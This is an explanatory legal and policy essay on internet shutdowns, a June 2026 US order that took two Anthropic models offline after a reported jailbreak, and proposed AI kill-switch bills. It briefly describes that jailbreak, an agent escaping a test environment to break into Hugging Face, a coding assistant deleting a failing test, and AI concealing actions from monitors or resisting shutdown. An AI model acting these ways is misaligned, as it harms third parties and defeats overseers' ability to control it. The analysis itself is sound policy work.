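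The judgment seems to have changed little in Russia. In 2025 the authorities throttled a huge number of unrelated sites that used Cloudflare. Russians can no longer take a case like this to the European Court, because the court cannot consider anything Russia did after 16 September 2022. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, had expelled Russia in March that year.

### The ECOWAS Court on Togo, Nigeria and Senegal

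The European judgments above concern blocked websites and platforms. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has ruled on shutdowns, and its judgments bind member states.

Togo cut off the internet for three days in September 2017 during anti-government protests. Amnesty International and other groups sued, and the government argued that the protests threatened national security. In June 2020 the ECOWAS Court held that Togo had violated freedom of expression, because no law authorised the shutdown. It ordered compensation and told the government not to do it again. But monitoring groups recorded social media restrictions in Togo during protests in June 2025.

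When Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021, the government also threatened to prosecute people who used it. Within weeks, the ECOWAS Court ordered the authorities not to prosecute or harass Twitter users, including those using VPNs, while it considered the case. This interim order did not require Nigeria to lift the block, and the government kept the block in place until January 2022. In July 2022, the court ruled that the block had been unlawful and told Nigeria not to repeat it.

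In May 2025 the ECOWAS Court ruled that Senegal had violated freedom of expression by cutting mobile internet during unrest in 2023. Users had regained access long before the ruling, as in the Togo and Nigeria cases. The UN human rights office warns that judges may also refuse to decide a case once a shutdown has ended, so it wants courts to be able to declare past shutdowns unlawful.

National courts can act sooner. The High Court of Zimbabwe ruled against a shutdown in January 2019, within a week of its start. In Zambia, a legal challenge led to a court-approved settlement in 2022 that limited future shutdowns. Kenyan bloggers and rights groups have challenged four shutdowns in their country's High Court, according to Access Now, and hope the case will set a precedent for the rest of Africa.

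### The case for allowing some shutdowns

Governments that defend shutdowns often point out that human rights law also requires them to protect life. Pakistan, for example, has suspended mobile service around public events to stop attackers from setting off bombs by phone. The Islamabad High Court found such suspensions unlawful in 2018, but Pakistan's Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2020. In Indonesia, a Jakarta court ruled in 2020 that the government's internet restrictions in Papua were unlawful, but the Constitutional Court upheld the government's power to restrict access the following year. India's Supreme Court has accepted that a complete ban on some forms of expression can be lawful.

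Some governments also justify shutdowns using the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates telecommunications. Article 34 lets states stop private communications that appear dangerous to their security, and Article 35 lets them suspend international service. The UN human rights office says states must still comply with human rights law when they use these provisions, and suggests revising the ITU constitution to make this explicit.

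The Covenant also lets states suspend some of their obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They may suspend freedom of expression, but not freedom of opinion. The government must officially proclaim the emergency and take only the measures the situation strictly requires. A government could justify a brief shutdown during an attack on these grounds, but it would struggle to justify one for an examination or an ordinary protest.

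The UN human rights office does not rule out shutting down a particular service in exceptional circumstances, but the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly has said that no circumstances can justify a shutdown.

The office's rule that blanket shutdowns are never lawful is easiest to defend for a whole country, where a government will almost always have a narrower option and people will almost always need the network for their own safety. The rule is less convincing for a small area. Suppose police find a bomb with a phone attached and want to switch off one cell tower for 20 minutes while they disarm it. This would cut off everyone nearby, but it could save their lives, and there might be no other way to stop the signal. The office does not say whether a cut this small counts as a blanket shutdown. Article 19(3) requires a judgment about each restriction, so an absolute ban is best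 understood as a prediction that large shutdowns will always fail the test.

### Whether the law protects access to an AI service

None of these treaties or judgments mentions AI models, so any protection for access to one must be inferred. The best textual support for such protection comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which applies Article 19(3) to any internet-based system for spreading information and names search engines as an example. A 2016 recommendation by the Council of Europe's member governments, which the European Court quotes in *Kharitonov*, applies the free-expression test to restrictions on messaging "or other applications". People use AI assistants to find information, translate it and write things for others to read, so an assistant probably fits both descriptions.

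The nurse in Lisbon has a right to receive information, and her patient has a right to receive the translated leaflet, so this argument doesn't depend on whether a model has rights. The provider may also have a freedom of expression claim. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by penalising it for refusing to remove political content from YouTube.

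The main objection is that a government might halt a model because of what it does rather than what people say through it. If a model were breaking into hospital networks, stopping it would be more like shutting down a dangerous machine than banning a newspaper. The committee requires a direct connection between the expression and the threat, which also fits such a case poorly because the threat would come from the intrusion.

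But the European cases suggest that a government's motive does not determine whether it has restricted expression. Turkey and Russia did not object to what Yıldırım and Kharitonov published, and both men still won. A government that halted a general-purpose assistant would similarly cut off many people who used it harmlessly. The danger would matter at the next stage, when the government has to justify the restriction. National security and public order are both listed aims, and stopping an attack on a hospital would be a much stronger justification than stopping a rumour.

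The objection is stronger for an AI system that does not communicate with the public. If a company used a model only to control machinery in a warehouse, halting the model would barely affect anyone's freedom of expression. The company would have to rely on other protections, such as property rights.

*Cengiz* and the earlier music case also suggest that a user's claim depends on whether she has alternatives to the blocked service. The nurse could probably translate the leaflet with another company's model, so a court might treat her like the listener who could find music elsewhere. A researcher whose work depended on a capability that only one model had would have a stronger claim. If a government halted every capable model at once, users would have no equivalent service, and their claims would be much stronger.

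By the same reasoning, a government would find it hard to justify halting an AI service for all users if the provider could stop the danger by disabling one capability or suspending one account. A full halt would be easier to defend if nobody could separate the dangerous capability from the rest of the model, at least until the provider found a way to do so.

The nurse might still have no court that could help her. If Portugal blocked the assistant, she could challenge the order in Portugal and eventually at the European Court. If the United States ordered the provider in Virginia to halt it, the European Convention would not apply, because the United States is not a party. The United States has joined the Covenant, but declared that people cannot rely on Article 19 directly in its courts. It has also long maintained that the treaty does not protect people outside its territory.

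## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) says the government had never before used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

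### From launch to return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5.21 pm, and Anthropic withdraws both models that night |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 |
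| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

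The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The letter actually required a licence for any transfer of the models to a foreign person or destination "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop such transfers immediately.

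The second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

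Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal restriction ended.

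### What the jailbreak allowed

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic said on 12 June that this one essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had seen the model find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. An attacker could build on such code, so the finding was more serious than the first statement suggested.

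David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" in a post quoted by New Kerala (2026). He said both the government and the partner that reported the jailbreak considered it serious.

Anthropic tested other models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still do everything described in the Amazon report after Fable 5 was withdrawn, by using another model.

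But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they do not show what the same technique would have achieved against harder targets, where Mythos 5's greater ability would matter most. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in Dawn. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

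Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. A Wall Street Journal report had linked the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. His answer does not establish that CAISI found a dangerous gap in the safeguards, though it could have found one even if it thought them strong overall.

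The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model was already limited to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards to defeat, yet the government allowed it back first. Lutnick's stated concern that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models' capabilities better explains why the order included Mythos 5.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

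Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It did not say in either of its statements whether officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5.

Both accounts could be largely true. Officials may have described the jailbreak to Amodei, who may have thought it too minor to justify pulling the model. They would then disagree more about how serious the jailbreak was than about what happened.

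Anthropic may have had very little time to respond. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first contacted it about the matter on the day of the order. The person also said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo (2026)). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision.

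Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

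However, OpenAI restricted access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. They held talks with OpenAI before launch, but issued Anthropic a legal order three days after launch.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export control law was an unusual basis for halting a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

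In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the authority plausible. He wrote before the letter became public, so he worked through what the department might be trying to control.

The model's weights fit the law best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

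The department might instead have been controlling the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. Most answers contain no such information. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

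The broadest theory is that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export. Rozenshtein doubted this, because the government has not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on the broadest theory. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and treated access to them as a "release". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website.

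Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented. The concern is a weak reason to cut off ordinary users in countries such as Portugal.

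The government's best reply is that repeated access could transfer much of the technology through distillation, even though the weights stay in Virginia. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this reply by comparing model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

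The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said an "is informed" letter did not require one.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech argued that the order exceeded the government's powers but dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process that President Trump set up on 2 June.

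### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The six questions show how little the order specified:

| Question | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models' capabilities, after a reported jailbreak |
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary, without a judge or an interagency review |
| Reach | In law, all foreign nationals; in practice, all users everywhere |
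| Duration | Until further notice |
| Review | One customer sued, but no court ruled |
| Restoration condition | None published; Anthropic could apply for licences or negotiate |

Lutnick's letter allowed US citizens and permanent residents to keep using both models. But he had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, so Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by relying on users' word that they were American. It therefore cut off millions of people the order did not cover, a result similar to overblocking.

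The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by naming organisations and including their foreign employees. Anthropic only had to recognise an approved organisation's account, without checking each user's nationality. This approach would be much harder to apply to a consumer product like Fable 5, because most of its users do not belong to a vetted organisation.

Who gets access under an allowlist also depends on who writes it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American, although the order had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

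### The effect on users and allies

Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and those people lost access to it without notice. The harm was probably smaller than that number suggests, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. If the Lisbon nurse's translation assistant had used Fable 5, it would have stopped that night, but its developer could have switched it to Opus 4.8.

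Legion LegalTech claimed much greater harm. It told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports the company's claim that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Three days is a short time to become dependent on a new model, though a start-up could build its plans around one quickly.

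British lawmakers complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the order cut off some of the people best placed to find new jailbreaks.

The suspension confirmed an existing worry among foreign governments. Chavez quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, who said in June that one aim of its new technology proposals was to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez doubts European ownership would be enough, because a European service may still depend on American chips, software or models. Leaders at the G7 summit that month reportedly discussed a channel through which trusted allies could regain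 access, which suggests they wanted more dependable access to American models and were not ready to give them up.

In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators warned the administration that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff (2026)). They said that the share price of one Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise shows what investors expected, but not that customers switched. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, suggests that companies that already depend on AI build in a second model, although he accepts that this may be expensive and inefficient.

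### Whether the government should have given Anthropic time to respond

Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government should have treated the jailbreak like an ordinary software vulnerability. Officials would disclose it to the company in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If the company missed the deadline, officials could require extra safeguards on the dangerous capability or limit the most capable models to vetted users. They would start with a global shutdown only if there was a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

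She would also require the government to show that people could not get the same capability from an open-weight or foreign model. Otherwise, a halt order takes a monitored service away from lawful users while attackers keep using a model that no US authority can switch off.

Maldonado sees the settlement as proof that narrower options existed. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted institutions was clearly one, but it is less clear that there was one for Fable 5. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which was not ready on 12 June. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. As a temporary measure, Anthropic might have sent all requests to look for flaws in code to Opus 4.8, which already answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. This would have inconvenienced programmers,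 but the nurse could have continued translating.

The case for acting at once is strongest if a jailbreak gives people a capability they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a simple prompt gave Fable 5's users that ability, attackers could find ways into banks and hospitals while the problem was being fixed, and they would still have them if the model was withdrawn later. Users who lost the model for a few days could use older ones. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the problem, giving him more time might have achieved nothing.

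An emergency halt was therefore defensible in principle, but the public evidence does not show that this jailbreak was an emergency. The most important question was whether other models had the same capability, and officials could have checked this quickly by giving them the same code. Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had already confirmed other models had the same level of capability. If officials distrusted that result, they could have suspended Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI repeated the test, with service resuming automatically unless CAISI found a capability that other models lacked.

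Deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough would still be difficult, because the industry has no agreed scale. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on taking attackers beyond existing tools. It might score higher on ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code.

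Companies should not write this scale alone, because they lose money whenever a high score leads to a model being taken offline. But a published scale would give both sides specific criteria to debate before an order is issued. In their August letter, the senators were still asking how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and what a company would have to do to get a restriction lifted.

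## Bills that would let the US government order AI systems offline

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require companies to build a shutdown mechanism, but would let them decide when to use it. Neither bill had become law by the start of December.

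### Which companies and models H.R. 9917 covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

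The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. On a literal reading, the bill could not have covered it before 2027. DHS could avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one system. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to make rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model for one account or for everyone. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would establish a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Under the bill's text, DHS would only have to consider requiring one.

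### What counts as a covered incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
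- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the first kind requires any harm. The fourth could be very broad, because AI systems often pursue unintended goals in small ways. A coding assistant arguably does this if it deletes a failing test when its user wanted the fault fixed. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could hardly justify a shutdown over a deleted test. But the definition leaves officials a lot of room to decide which incidents are serious enough to justify one.

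In other ways the emergency power is narrower than its supporters suggest. It requires an incident that has already happened, so if DHS learned that a model was likely to cause a disaster next week, it could not issue an order unless the model had already done something on the list. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the power more broadly in Lieu's announcement, saying it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

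### An order from determination to court

Suppose the provider in Virginia updates the model behind the Lisbon nurse's translation assistant. Thousands of companies use the same model to pay invoices, and after the update it misreads some currencies and overpays their suppliers. The companies lose $100 million that they cannot recover. The model took $150 million of computing to develop and earned $800 million last year, so the bill covers it. Nobody intended the overpayments, so they count as a covered incident.

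1. The provider has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, though DHS may hear about it sooner from the companies that lost money.
2. On 1 March, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred and issues an order. It does not need their agreement or a judge's approval.
3. The provider must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of how it has been running), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order. CISA then has to verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means.
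4. The provider has until 3 March, 48 hours after the order, to ask DHS to reconsider. It must obey the order in the meantime.
5. If the provider asks on 3 March, DHS has until 8 March to answer. If DHS says nothing by then, the request has failed.
6. The provider has until 30 April, 60 days after the order, to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

A proportionate order would probably stop the model from making payments, or suspend the accounts using it to make them, and let the nurse keep using it to translate. DHS could still order the provider to stop all inference if it thought nothing narrower would work quickly enough. The nurse could not appeal under the bill, because only the company that received the order can. A business like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have to find another legal route.

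The D.C. Circuit could suspend the order while it considered the case, as appeals courts generally can with agency orders. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a model that brings in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be almost 15 times daily revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the maximum fine. DHS could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, but it could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order.

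One exception could weaken the emergency power. A failure to comply does not count as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a flaw found in a routine check, but the exception applies to the whole section, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could also claim it.

### Whether the bill would have covered the incidents behind it

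Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents, the breach of Hugging Face and the jailbreak that led to the June order against Anthropic. It is doubtful whether either would have counted as a covered incident.

In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

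The government could argue that the test ended when the agent got out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the breach was part of its evaluation, which was still running.

The agent used one of OpenAI's GPT models and another model that the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI did not offer the unreleased model to anyone and presumably earned nothing from it. DHS might have been able to act against the GPT model, if that model met the revenue test, while the unreleased one kept running.

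It is also unclear how DHS would have classified the breach under the bill. Unless it cost at least $100 million, DHS would probably have had to classify it as concealment or a loss of control. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that the system was "directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI wanted its models to find ways into computer systems, but it presumably did not want them to attack another company. Escaping the test environment also looks like the kind of unauthorised change to safety restrictions that the bill lists as an example of a loss of control.

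Congress could remove most of this doubt by exempting a test only while it affects nobody outside the test, and by covering unreleased models that a company runs internally.

Fable 5 was on the market at the time of the June jailbreak, so the testing exemption would not have applied, but the jailbreak caused no reported deaths or large losses. DHS could perhaps have called it a loss of control, arguing that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but that reading would cover almost any successful jailbreak. The bill's list does not include the Commerce Department's stated concern about foreign military intelligence, though the department could use its export powers again because H.R. 9917 leaves them in force.

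### How the bill compares with earlier powers

| | H.R. 9917 | S. 3480, as amended in 2010 | Eshoo's 2020 bill | India's 2024 rules | CISA emergency directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An actual or imminent cyberattack that threatens critical networks | An imminent and specific threat to life or national security | A public emergency, or the interest of public safety | A substantial threat to an agency's information security |
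| Who decides | DHS, through CISA | The President declares; a DHS official gives the orders | The President | A home secretary | DHS, through CISA |
| Reach | One company's AI system, possibly for all users everywhere | Critical infrastructure on a DHS list | Communications facilities under Section 706 | Telecoms services in a stated area | Systems used by federal civilian agencies |
| Duration | No limit | 30 days, renewable up to a limit | 48 hours after notice, unless Congress approves more or its leaders extend it | 15 days for each order | The shortest practicable period |
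| Review | DHS reconsiders; then the D.C. Circuit | Congress must approve long extensions | Congress votes; its auditor reports | A committee of officials; courts if someone sues | Notice to the White House budget office |
| Restoration condition | None | None | None | None | Usually repair steps |

H.R. 9917 gives the company a clearer route to a court than the other four do, and it defines the trigger for an order mostly as a list of events. It also requires the government to check that the company has carried out the order, which would have been useful when agencies wrongly told CISA they had patched their Cisco firewalls. DHS must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

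The bill is weakest on how an order ends. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test a company must meet before restarting the model. By contrast, orders under S. 3480, Eshoo's bill and India's rules expire unless renewed, and CISA's directives usually include repair steps.

The deadlines for appeals make this worse. Suppose the provider in Virginia spends three months correcting the payments fault. By then it has missed the deadlines for asking DHS to reconsider under the bill and for appealing to the D.C. Circuit. It could ask DHS informally to lift the order, and might be able to sue under general administrative law if DHS refused. It could also argue that the order was no longer proportionate, but the bill provides no procedure for doing so.

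DHS could fill both gaps by writing an end date and a list of repairs into each order. The bill neither prevents nor requires this.

### Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

A bill from Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would leave companies to decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

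Paul, who had tried in 2020 to remove the President's power to close communications networks, thought the requirement was too open-ended. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy said another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection stopped the shortcut but did not show how many senators supported the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

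Leaving companies in control of the off switch would avoid giving officials a power they could abuse, but it would also leave the decision to the people who lose money when a model goes offline. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to withdraw Fable 5 in June, Kennedy's approach would not have changed the outcome, since Anthropic could already switch the model off.

### Objections to a mandated switch

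In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, policy analyst Luke O'Grady (2026) argues that a mandated switch would give attackers a target. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read encrypted messages. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. O'Grady accepts that the comparison has limits, because the chip put the privacy of messages at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. He worries about banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents.

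The comparison is weaker for hosted models. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, so providers already have the ability the bill would require. The bill would also have DHS send an order for the company's own staff to carry out, without giving the government a key or a connection to the company's servers.

An attacker could impersonate an official and order a shutdown, or steal the login of an employee who can stop the model. DHS kept its protocol for mobile shutdowns secret to guard against impersonation. H.R. 9917 does not require companies to secure the shutdown mechanism or authenticate orders, so CISA would have to address both in its rules.

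O'Grady also asks why a foreign government would rely on American AI agents that Washington can switch off. Foreign governments already have this worry because of the June order. A law that defined when a shutdown could be ordered and allowed challenges in court might reassure them slightly, but only if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose.

Thierer expects that a mandate would create a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. Regulation can have this effect, but his main example is the American commercial drone industry, which he says years of approvals held back. H.R. 9917 does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Its minimum is also narrow. A company that can switch its model off has not shown that the model is safe, and customers would still have reasons to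 prefer a safer one. DHS would have to revisit the rules every year, so it could raise the minimum.

His concern about abuse is harder to answer. He calls a government-mandated switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The proportionality requirement and review by the D.C. Circuit offer some protection, but the order takes effect before the court rules. An administration that wanted to punish a company could find an incident that arguably fits the loss-of-control definition, and the company would lose customers while it waited for a ruling. A harm threshold for all four kinds of incident would make this harder.

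Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". If he is right, requiring companies to keep their existing ability to stop a model would be a small burden. Supporters of the bill want to make sure companies still have that ability when systems become more capable.

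Gates is right that an off switch is little use to someone who does not know what a system is doing. H.R. 9917 gives a company 15 days to report an incident, whereas CISA gave agencies less than a day to report on SolarWinds. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in September, is closer to what he wants. It would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write standards for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and revoking their access.

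Halting one model may not stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its memory and instructions and connects it to tools. If OpenAI cut off the model, the harness could switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. This conclusion is too strong for an agent that depends on a few hosted models, because each provider could refuse its requests, but it is more convincing for an agent that can run an open-weight model on machines nobody has found.

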